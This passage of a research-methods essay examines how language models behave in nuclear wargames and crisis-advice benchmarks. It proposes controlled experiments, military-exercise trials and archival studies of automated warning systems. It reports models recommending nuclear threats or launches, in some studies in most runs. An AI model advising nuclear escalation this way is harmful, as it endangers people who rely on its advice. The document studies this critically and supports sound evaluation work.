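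Panda and Reddie look to the models' training text for an explanation. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, while few writers discuss how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private meetings, so those doubts never reach the training text. A model trained on this material would have been trained on far more arguments for standing firm than for backing down.

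Both the model and the game affect how far play escalates. When GPT-5.2 played itself in Payne's alliance scenario, neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns, while Claude and Gemini climbed to a strategic threat with the same scenario, menu and scoring. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from a later stage of training, in which human raters reward answers they find helpful and harmless. But GPT-5.2 escalated sharply in the scenarios with deadlines. League and Dawson have also seen models fall back on their training text in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board.

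### A two-by-two experiment

League and Dawson propose varying the goal and the move format separately, with one fixed model version and one scenario. This gives four versions of the game:

| Main cause of escalation | A: own goals, free moves | B: own goals, menu | C: set goal, free moves | D: set goal, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | high | high | high | high |
| Goal set by the game | low | low | high | high |
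| Menu of moves | low | high | low | high |

Each entry is the rate of nuclear use that an explanation predicts if it is the only one at work. League and Dawson's own runs look like A and C, and Payne's game is closest to D because its rules defined winning. Their combined results fit the second row, but the two teams may have used different models, and there are no results for B.

The same model would play both Red and Blue, in separate sessions. In versions C and D, Red's briefing would include one extra sentence telling it to settle the dispute on its terms. In A and B, a sentence of similar length would tell Red to decide its own aims. The menu should include as many ways to back down as to escalate. In all four versions, the model would write its orders in prose, and coders who don't know which version the orders came from would decide whether they amount to nuclear use. Otherwise, a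 difference between menus and free moves might only reflect different ways of counting nuclear use. The consequences of each move should also follow the same fixed rules in every version.

If the letters stand for the share of games with nuclear use, the two main quantities are:

- average effect of the goal = [(C − A) + (D − B)] / 2
- interaction = (D − B) − (C − A)

The interaction shows whether a goal increases nuclear use more when the model also has a menu. With 100 games per version and nuclear use in around half of them, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 14 percentage points. An interaction would have to be 28 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it. That is enough for a first study, and 400 games cost little to run when no people have to play them.

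High rates in all four versions would be hard to reconcile with League and Dawson's explanation. But they would not prove Panda and Reddie right, because the scenario or the later stage of training could also cause them. A more direct test would be to take a model whose developer has released its parameters, then train one copy further on texts about ending wars and another on equally long texts about coercion. If the two copies then played the four versions alike, the training-text explanation would become much less plausible.

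As a second control, some games should give Red a peaceful goal, such as reaching a settlement both sides can accept, because having any goal might make a model more single-minded. If nuclear use rises only with the coercive goal, the increase comes from the content of the goal rather than from having one.

### Why more runs do not remove a bias

Repeating a game reduces random error. It does nothing about a lean that the model brings to every game, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale. If the researchers want to know how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons, the expected squared error of an estimate from one model is:

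bias² + p(1 − p) / n

More runs give a more precise estimate of a language model's rate of nuclear use, but they don't correct for differences between the model and people. Suppose human teams would use nuclear weapons in 20 per cent of games, while the model does so in 60 per cent. With 10 runs, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. With 1,000 runs, it falls to about 1.5 points, but the model's rate is still about 40 points too high as an estimate of the human rate.

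If the study tests the model's advice, the 60 per cent is the finding rather than an error, and the thousand runs are worthwhile. The result still applies only to that model with those prompts.

Adding players doesn't reduce the effect of a model's biases if every player is a copy of that model. In a simulation described in a policy brief by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), each game had eight "nation agents" that all ran on the same model, chosen from five that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Averaging results over different models is better, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share biases. Comparing two conditions removes a bias only if it is equal in both.

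### Comparison with people, and with the same question asked again

In the best-known comparison with experts, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models the same Taiwan game that 214 national security experts had played. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with the scenario. They also failed to reproduce the differences between kinds of player. Developers have since replaced those models, so the comparison is out of date. The game also had no nuclear options, so its results can't serve as a human benchmark for nuclear use. Its design, in which people and models face the same crisis, is still the one to copy.

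More recent studies have tested models on a much larger scale but without people. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The researchers shuffled the options every time.

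In the escalation scenarios, each model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The share of answers with either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The country being advised affected the answers more than the added sentences did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States, while the added sentences changed no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be appropriate, because their nuclear doctrines differ.

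The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A government could therefore get quite different advice by asking the same question twice. Consistent models were not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

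Jensen and colleagues used a menu but set no winning condition, so their benchmark comes closest to the missing version B. The low rate of nuclear use counts somewhat against the idea that a menu alone causes escalation. But each model made a single decision with no opponent, whereas Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would do so in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, if the turns were independent. Repeated opportunities can explain part of the difference in nuclear use between the two studies, but probably not all of it.

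GPT-5.2 appears in both studies and in a third, where its result was even more extreme. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, the state's leaders expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 90 English-language runs. The same model can look restrained or reckless depending on the task. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion, but the three studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

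Touchent's main aim was to vary the language, so the models received the prompts in English, Japanese, French or Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. The prompts never mentioned civilians or morality. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, it did so in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese ones. In that same scenario, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of English runs and 13 per cent of Japanese ones, but five models launched in most runs whatever the language.

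Because another Claude model had translated the prompts, the Japanese text might have differed in meaning as well as language. A second experiment dealt with this by separating the language of the prompt from the language in which Sonnet had to reason:

| Launch rate when a launch was unnecessary | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

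With the same English prompt, an instruction to reason in Japanese cut launches by more than half. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons often discusses their victims, and the Japanese reasoning did contain more moral language, but the experiment doesn't test what causes the effect. It also doesn't cover Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Urdu or Korean. All of Jensen and colleagues' prompts were in English, so their results for North Korea or Pakistan may not match the answers officials there would get if they asked in their own language.

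### What every study should report

The exact model version matters because companies update models under the same name. Payne lists the identifier of each model he used, but only Claude's contains a date, so someone who repeats the study may unknowingly test a different version of GPT-5.2 or Gemini. League and Dawson name no models in their article. They recommend storing models locally for serious studies, which prevents updates but rules out many of the most advanced models.

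Researchers should publish their full prompts and settings, along with the scoring rules and any instructions to a model that acts as umpire. In Touchent's study, adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. Readers could easily miss such an instruction if they saw only a summary of the prompt.

A study needs to report both how many scenarios it used and how many times it ran each version of each one, because many runs of one scenario don't replace a range of scenarios. Payne mostly played each combination of models and scenario once, so his games can't show how much the outcome would vary between identical games. Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt five times, which does show that variation.

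Language models' rates of nuclear use are better compared with those of people who play the same game, with the same menu of options and the same scoring, than with the historical record, which Payne uses when he calls his rates remarkably high. The people should play the same game because human players' rates differed widely between SIGNAL and Schneider and colleagues' game. Without people in Payne's game, nobody can tell whether his models are more warlike than human players or whether his rules would bring out the same behaviour in anyone. A study without a human benchmark should limit its conclusions to the models.

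The models that Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues tested all predate mid-2026, so the rates they found may not hold for newer models. Each rerun on a new model should include one of the old models, to show whether a change in the results comes from the new model or from the testing software. It should also include scenarios that the researchers have never published, because a new model may have been trained on the published ones and on articles explaining which answers worried people.

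## Putting experiments inside government exercises

A language model in a simulation answers alone and within seconds. In a real headquarters, its advice would pass through a watch officer, an intelligence staff and a deputy before it reached the commander, and any of them could delay it, soften it or leave it out. Military exercises bring these people together with the message systems and approval rules they would use in a crisis. The debate about decision time also lacks measurements of how many minutes pass between a warning and an order with and without the software, and exercises offer a way to collect them.

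Serving officers also catch errors that other players would probably miss. In the Arctic game that the National Security Institute at George Mason University held for NATO defence attachés, a language model playing Russia declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" and cited a 1974 treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. Advice with such mistakes is less dangerous when its readers can spot them, so a test on students could exaggerate the danger.

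Government organisers can also require military operators to play in wargames, which outside organisers can't do, according to officials quoted in *Defense Analysis* (2023). The report is a review of the Pentagon's wargames by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's staff watched a Navy logistics game with more than 200 participants, enough for 24 teams of eight.

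### Why an ordinary exercise is not an experiment

Under the Pentagon's definition, which GAO cites, the purpose of an exercise is training and evaluation. An organiser who wants every staff to practise with new software has no reason to withhold it from half, so there is no control condition.

Many exercises also follow a script. Blackwell (2020) studied Cold War nuclear exercises in *Cognitive Hyper-Dissonance*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. He found that Soviet planners favoured one-sided, scripted exercises for headquarters staff, while NATO preferred two-sided field exercises with free play. If a script calls for nuclear use on the second day, the scriptwriter chose the strike, so it reveals little about the players.

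Free-play exercises have no script, but organisers still usually run each one only once. Phillip Pournelle, a retired US Navy commander who designs wargames, told a conference covered by Seapower (2023) that a single game predicts "'a' future, not 'the' future".

### Adding a test without spoiling the exercise

An experiment can fit into a few hours of a week-long exercise. It uses command cells, which are small staffs with a commander who can issue orders. Each cell plays two short crises and has the decision aid in one of them, chosen at random. Without this design, organisers would tend to give the software to the units keenest to have it, whose commanders may also be bolder. Every cell uses the aid once, so no unit misses its training.

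The two crises have to be similar but not identical. In crisis A, Red might jam the satellite that warns Blue of missile launches, and in crisis B a cyberattack might shut down one of Blue's warning radars. Pilot games without the aid should show that staffs escalate about equally often in both.

During play, the computer system logs when each recommendation arrives, when the commander sees it, when an order goes out, and whether the order follows, changes or rejects the advice. The number of overrides alone doesn't show how well commanders judged the advice, because rejecting good advice is as much a mistake as accepting bad advice. Organisers therefore need to plant a faulty recommendation, as in the scripted test of a decision aid for ordinary wargames. The faulty recommendation might be to put nuclear forces on alert because of an attack that never happened.

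The planted error should come at the end of the second crisis, after the cells have issued the orders that count for the main comparison. If it came earlier, the results would mix the effect of having an aid with the effect of having a faulty one, and cells that had caught the error might become more suspicious of everything that followed. Half the cells would receive the false message from the aid and half from a human intelligence officer. Controllers should keep the message on the exercise network and tell everyone at the end that it was false.

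A clerk then removes any mention of the software from the orders. The clerk also removes the times, because unusually quick orders would reveal which cells had the aid. Two scorers who don't know which cells had it separately judge whether each set of orders meets the preregistered definition of escalation, such as raising the alert level of nuclear forces or attacking a new kind of target.

### A worked example with 24 cells

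With 24 cells, the draw can balance both the order and the pairing of crisis and aid:

| Number of cells | First crisis | Second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A with the aid | B without |
| 6 | A without | B with the aid |
| 6 | B with the aid | A without |
| 6 | B without | A with the aid |

Suppose that 16 cells act the same way twice, escalating in both crises or in neither. They don't show which way the aid pushes people, so the test depends on the eight cells that escalated only once. If the aid had no effect, each of those eight would be as likely to have escalated without it as with it, since chance decided which crisis came with the aid. The two-sided sign test treats them as eight tosses of a fair coin and asks how often the tosses would come out at least this lopsided, in either direction:

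- all eight escalate only with the aid: p = 2 × 1/256 ≈ 0.008
- seven of the eight do: p = 2 × (1 + 8)/256 ≈ 0.07

A single cell separates strong evidence from a result that misses the usual 5 per cent standard. If only five cells had acted differently, the result would have missed that standard even if all five had differed in the same direction (p = 0.06).

Because all eight are on the same side, the researchers can claim that this aid made some of these cells escalate in these two crises. They can be much less certain about how often it does so, because the estimated rise of 8 cells in 24, or 33 percentage points, has a 95 per cent interval from roughly 12 to 50. They can't extend the claim to other software, longer crises or heads of government. The result covers nuclear use only if the cells had that option and some of them took it.

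If eight of the 24 cells decided differently with and without the aid, and seven of those escalated only with it, the result would not be statistically significant. That would not show that the aid is harmless, because the estimated rise in escalation would still be 25 percentage points. A study of 24 cells often misses real effects, even when each cell is compared with itself. If 30 per cent of cells would escalate only with the aid and 5 per cent only without it, the study would give a significant result about 43 per cent of the time. To raise that to the usual 80 per cent, the share escalating only with the aid would have to be about 45 per cent.

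The planted error gives even weaker evidence because it compares only 12 cells with 12 others. If two cells acted on the human officer's wrong assessment and eight acted on the software's, Fisher's exact test would give p = 0.04. If three cells rather than two acted on the officer's, p would be 0.10.

Organisers could get around this by combining results from an exercise that recurs every year. If another 24 cells gave seven out of eight again, the combined count of 14 out of 16 would have a p-value of 0.004. The organisers would need to plan to combine the two years before seeing the first result, and to keep the aid unchanged.

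### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has come closest to running such tests. In a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies and an Air Force coding team spend two weeks building AI tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The published accounts compare military decisions made with and without AI, but they don't mention nuclear weapons.

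In the first trial, in April 2025, battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then through similar ones with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, quotes the programme's leader as saying that average decision time fell seven-fold and that machine errors were "on par with human error". Practice may explain part of the gain, because the runs with the software came second.

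The second trial, in July 2025, involved choosing the best weapon to destroy a given target. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* again reports that the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes, but that not all of the machine's plans would have worked (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Both accounts could be true if the human staff made mistakes just as often, but neither gives a human error rate.

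Even the software's speed in this trial is unclear. The programme's director put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain from Claude's figures for plans per second. Two companies each generated over 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No battle manager could check that many, so the human's choice would depend heavily on how the software ranked the options.

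A DefenseScoop reporter who watched part of the trial saw developers sitting beside the battle managers and using their comments to improve the software. That is a good way to build a tool, but it meant the treatment kept changing during the experiment.

The most striking results come from the third trial, in September 2025, in which the tools drew up whole plans of action. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best software produced viable plans 97 per cent of the time. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable. But this compares the best of seven teams' tools with typical human performance. Even if all seven tools were equally good, the best result would usually beat the average by luck. Henley also doesn't report who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. One lieutenant said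 that her trust in the AI had grown although some of its answers were only "about 80% solutions". Planting an error in the AI's plans would have shown whether she and her colleagues could still catch its mistakes.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three of these AI functions in a larger trial, called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain as saying that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier, but the team had also had a week's practice. The director told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that the analysis was still under way and gave only "initial trends". A further DASH again compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that this time vendors and operators could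 see performance measures for each run immediately. This may have encouraged them to work towards those measures.

None of these accounts gives the number of crews, mentions a random order of runs or reports a margin of error. The Air Force could fix much of this cheaply by freezing the software for the last two days, drawing lots for the order of runs and asking outside officers to score the plans blind. The trials already have a baseline condition, and the organisers keep them unclassified so that allies can join. A test of escalation would also need a different task, because battle managers who have to choose the best weapon to destroy a target cannot decide against attacking it.

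### Fifteen attachés against an AI Russia

The National Security Institute's November 2025 game was about escalation but had no control condition. In its scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Fifteen attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries had 30 minutes per turn to agree on a response by majority. Off-the-shelf ChatGPT chose Russia's moves, using a prompt that set out Russian priorities and weighted institutions such as the defence ministry. A gamemaster checked the moves only for obvious errors.

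When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coastguard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic oil and released staged film of the incident. In response, some attachés wanted to press on and others urged restraint. The AI made no direct nuclear threat at any point in the game. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia found its play coherent, but the specialists thought it was more measured than the Kremlin would be.

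The lack of nuclear threats is weak evidence of how AI behaves in a crisis, because the prompt penalised escalation, as the Institute acknowledges. In Payne's simulations, where the rules rewarded escalation, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game. The Institute also concludes that the AI forced the attachés to make the sort of hard choices that a human opponent would have. That is plausible, but no human team played Russia for comparison.

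One game with one group of players yields a single observation, however senior the players are. For a proper comparison, the Institute could seat attachés at several tables and randomly assign half of the tables to play against a team of Russia specialists and half to play against the AI. Both opponents would send written moves through the gamemaster after the same delay, so that the players couldn't tell which they faced. The Institute could also run a separate set of games without the penalty in the prompt. Attachés are scarce, so either study would probably need several sessions.

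### Officers who play to doctrine, and sponsors who choose the scenario

A common objection to exercises is that officers follow doctrine, or do what they think their superiors want, instead of showing what they would do in a crisis. The two habits affect an experiment differently. Officers who stick to doctrine will mostly act the same way with and without the aid, which makes a real effect harder to find but doesn't create a false one. Their behaviour may also be realistic, since many would stick to doctrine in a real crisis. Organisers can still include some crises that doctrine doesn't clearly cover.

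Deference to superiors is a bigger problem because it can differ between the two conditions. If officers know that their chief has championed the software, they may follow its advice to please him, and the researchers will mistake this deference for automation bias. To limit this, organisers can keep the cells' superiors out of the room and promise to keep results out of performance reports. They can also ask each officer for a private recommendation before the cell discusses the aid's advice. If most members privately reject the advice and the cell then follows it, deference is a likely reason. As another check, organisers could repeat the test with recently retired officers, who have no promotion to lose.

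There is better evidence of bias among the people who commission and run games. Officials and contractors told GAO that an organiser can design a wargame so that it will probably reach a conclusion chosen in advance. Organisers inside a command may want to spare it embarrassment, and a contractor may want the next contract. One command began to suspect that an aerospace company was using a wargame to promote systems it sold. Anyone with access to enough results could check whether the services' wargames invariably "validate" the services' own concepts, a question raised in an article on War on the Rocks. DASH is open to the same suspicion because the unit that hosts the trials writes the scenarios, and the results shape what the Air Force buys.

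Some safeguards already exist. Federally funded research centres can refuse to run a game if the sponsor compromises their objectivity. Contractors told GAO that they separate their wargaming staff from the offices that deal with acquisition. Wargamers at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory don't report to their sponsors, so they can resist pressure more easily.

For an experiment, the sponsor could approve a pool of a dozen crises, including false alarms in which the right response is to wait. An outside body could then draw the two that the cells play. Once the organisers have settled the rules on consent and publication, that body could also hold the preregistration, sealed if the exercise is secret.

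Unwelcome results can also go unreported. GAO found that the Pentagon had no department-wide approach to managing wargame data, and that some results went unrecorded or never left the organisation that produced them. A service that circulated only its successful trials could make a useless AI aid look valuable. GAO recommended reporting standards in 2023 and the Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open, along with six of the other nine.

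### What a rival sees

An exercise can add to the danger it is meant to study, because other states watch it and can misread it. Blackwell counted 208 land-based nuclear exercises between 1950 and 1990, 113 of them American and 95 Soviet, and concluded that each side misread the other's capabilities and intentions. American troops found two of their small atomic weapons, a demolition charge and the Davy Crockett recoilless rifle, almost useless in practice, but the Soviets watched the exercises and became convinced that both were highly effective. Soviet scenarios always began with a NATO attack, but this never persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims were defensive.

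The two sides' exercises also reinforced each other. Soviet planners expected a European war to turn nuclear quickly because that regularly happened in NATO's exercises. In the 1960s, American intelligence saw that Warsaw Pact exercises turned nuclear at the same point as NATO's, usually within the first two days of fighting. This timing may have suited the people writing the exercises, but it became evidence of what the enemy would do.

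Blackwell had no records for comparing what one side meant to communicate in each exercise with what the other understood, so his conclusion is an overall judgement from declassified reports and training material rather than a measured error rate. He also doesn't show that any of these misreadings brought the two sides closer to war.

The same thing could happen with a test of AI. If a rival learned that Blue's command cells had raised a nuclear alert on the advice of software, it might conclude that Blue was preparing to automate its launch decisions, and speed up its own automation in response. Organisers can reduce this risk by using invented states, keeping the test off operational networks and avoiding periods of tension. They can also tell the rival about the experiment in advance. The rival may not believe them, but otherwise it will have to interpret whatever fragments its intelligence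 services pick up. The 24-cell test would lose little from these precautions, because it measures the orders officers write and doesn't require any missile launchers to move.

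## Studying past decisions to automate warning systems

Researchers can use government archives to test the claim that automation leads people to trust machines too much. The archives hold records of how American and Soviet officials have repeatedly had to decide, since the late 1950s, which warning tasks to give to machines and which to leave to people. Unlike exercises, in which officers know that no missiles are coming, these decisions involved real warning systems, where a mistake could have started a war.

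Each case in a study of past warning systems should be a decision to automate a task or to keep a human step. Most writing on the subject starts from false alarms instead, which makes the claim much harder to test.

### Why famous alarms make a poor sample

Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* is a typical list of false alarms, including the Greenland radar that mistook the rising moon for missiles in 1960 and the American computers that reported a Soviet attack in 1979. Lists like this leave out the upgrades that never caused a notable alarm and the tasks that officials chose not to automate, so readers have nothing to compare the alarms with.

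Suppose a country made 25 upgrades to its warning systems, 20 of which replaced a human step with a machine. Five of the 25 later produced a famous alarm, and all five were automated. This would be weak evidence that automation causes alarms, because five upgrades picked at random from the 25 would all be automated 29 per cent of the time.

Famous alarms are also a tiny share of the signals warning staff assess. American command posts discuss suspicious signals in conference calls, which begin with duty officers and bring in more senior people if the threat looks real. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counts 3,703 routine calls between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day, and another 147 about signals that might have been a threat to North America. Only four incidents reached the second stage, and none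 reached the third, which would have included the president.

### A list of upgrades

The study begins with a sampling frame, a list of every major change to a country's warning system in a fixed period, whether or not anything went wrong. For the United States, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, cover most of the early systems. A NORAD history from 1962 adds a system for reporting nuclear explosions. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. For the 1980s, GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) describes five modernisation programmes. A first version of the list might look like this:

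| System | Date | Task for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System | first site opened in 1960 | detect missiles over the Arctic and predict where they will land |
| Nuclear detonation reporting | approved in 1960 | report nuclear explosions in North America |
| Coastal radars | fully working in 1971 | detect missiles from submarines |
| Over-the-horizon radar | 1968 | detect launches in the Soviet Union and China |
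| Defense Support Program | first operational satellite in 1971 | detect the heat of a missile launch |
| NORAD's 427M computers | on line in 1979 | process warnings and send them to other command posts |
| Five modernisation programmes | none working by 1989 | process and transmit warning data |

The list should include proposals that officials rejected, since those show where they wanted to keep a person or an extra check. Around 1960, for example, Air Force headquarters refused to let the Greenland radar send its data straight to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers. SAC had to get the data from NORAD instead.

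One upgrade can involve several decisions, because detecting a missile, passing on the warning and alerting the bombers are separate tasks. Some upgrades replaced an older machine rather than a person. These cases can't show what happens when a human step is removed, but they can show whether staff check less as a system ages. If there are too many cases to study them all, researchers should choose a random sample and report separately on any famous cases they add.

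Before reading the files, the researchers write down what each rival explanation predicts:

- **Excessive trust:** staff check less as a system builds up a good record, and officials drop cross-checks because they believe the machine.
- **Time pressure:** staff check less when missiles would arrive sooner, whether the warning comes from a machine or a person.
- **Money and bureaucracy:** weak checks survive because nobody will pay for better ones, even though the operators have complained.
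- **Learning from failure:** officials add human checks after a false alarm.

A command might keep a faulty computer because it trusts it or because it can't afford a replacement, and outsiders can't see which. Researchers can use budget requests, complaints and minutes to distinguish the two, but only if those records date from before the accident.

### The coding sheet

Coders fill in the same fields for every decision. The right-hand column of the table below shows the entries for NORAD's outgoing warnings. They come from Hart and Goldwater's report and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit of the 427M computers.

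| Field | What the coder records | NORAD's outgoing warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Task | what the machine does, and who or what did it before | formats warnings and sends them to three other command posts; replaced older equipment |
| Time available | minutes from launch to impact | about 30 for land-based missiles, fewer for those from submarines |
| Cross-checks | independent sources that staff could consult | satellites and the newest coastal radars, whose data reached every command post directly |
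| Authority to override | who could reject a warning, and what had to happen first | NORAD's commander could declare it false, but SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack |
| Known faults | problems on record before any accident | too little computing capacity; 49 missile-warning requirements postponed |
| Overrides | how often staff rejected the output, and out of how many cases | no records of computer faults before June 1980 |
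| Later changes | checks added or removed, and the reason | the commander now releases all outgoing warnings |
| Documents | type, date and omissions | a Senate report, an audit and partly censored memos |

When a file doesn't mention a check, coders should enter "not recorded" and never "no check", because clerks rarely record a routine telephone call that settled a question.

Two coders should work independently, and the researchers should report how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

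κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each find an independent cross-check in 80 per cent of 40 decisions, and they agree on 34 of the 40, or 85 per cent. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, by chance alone. Kappa is then 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53, which suggests that the definition of a cross-check needs refining.

Coders should also read the files on a decision before those on any alarm that followed, since a warning buried in a memo looks much more important to someone who knows about the alarm. When documents conflict, coders should record both versions and give more weight to the one written closer to the event. For instance, GAO lists 6 June 1980 among the incidents that reached the second stage of conference calls. Hart and Goldwater do not, and the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*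 (1980), written that day, is probably right to put the incident below that stage.

### Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, days after the first early-warning site opened at Thule in Greenland, radar echoes from the moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado. According to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. But according to the Air Force's official account, Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, the system predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues add that Strategic Air Command also treated it as false.

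The staff had little reason to trust the system yet. The Air Force declared the site fit for manual operation only on 31 December, and for automatic operation a month later. To save money, it had also left the tracking radars meant to reduce false alarms out of the first phase. The episode therefore shows a human check working on a new and incomplete system, and fits the budget explanation better than the one about trust.

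Engineers then stopped moon echoes from reaching the computer, and in July 1961 they made a similar change for satellites. Each fix automated a judgement that staff had been making. Automation can grow this way without anyone deciding to remove a person, so coders should treat fixes as decisions too.

The incident is well documented for its age. Both official histories are now public and agree on the main facts, but they cover the alarm in only a few sentences. Duty logs would be more useful, especially those from later years, when the staff were used to the system.

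### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, simulated data from a test of the 427M computers got into the live warning system and appeared as a mass Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers checked the raw satellite data and called the radar sites, and found no sign of an attack.

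After four months of tests, NORAD's commander told the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it, although newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape.

Before the alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing software and been turned down for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a guide to 20 declassified documents. GAO also found that NORAD had protested against some of the standard military computers it was told to use. The people closest to the machine did not trust it too much, but they lacked the money and authority to replace or protect it.

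The next failure began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles on their own screens. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos in NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD's screens got their data by another route, so the people responsible for the warning couldn't see what their computer was sending.

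Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different figures. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

SAC's bomber crews nevertheless started their engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so the crews' response was not automation bias. Forces can go on alert because of a false warning that nobody believes. The Pentagon's duty officer then moved the conference call to the second stage to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That step required Pacific Command, under standing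 procedures, to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left the ground after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

The changes that followed mostly strengthened human checks. NORAD's commander took over the release of outgoing warnings, and SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds under most conditions before alerting the bombers. A software fix installed after 3 June had failed to catch the same fault three days later, which may have made officials more willing to rely on people. But GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, notes that false events had continued.

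This is the best-documented of the five cases, and it counts against a simple version of the trust claim. But everyone who checked the warnings did so in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, points out that the same errors could have had worse results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Hart and Goldwater questioned whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false data.

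### The Soviet cases

The satellite alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov decided not to report as an attack, is hard to code, although it is usually told as proof that people can resist machines. The account comes largely from what Petrov said years later, and no Soviet duty log or inquiry appears to be public. Without those records, a coder can enter that one officer doubted one warning, but not whether his instructions allowed him to, whether colleagues would have done the same, or what the Soviet military changed afterwards.

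Petrov's system and the Thule site were both new when they gave their false alarms, and the 427M computers were still in testing in 1979. Staff should be most likely to trust a system too much after it has worked well for years, so these famous alarms come from the period when excessive trust should be least likely. A better test would follow one system over time and compare how staff handled doubtful warnings in its first, fifth and tenth years.

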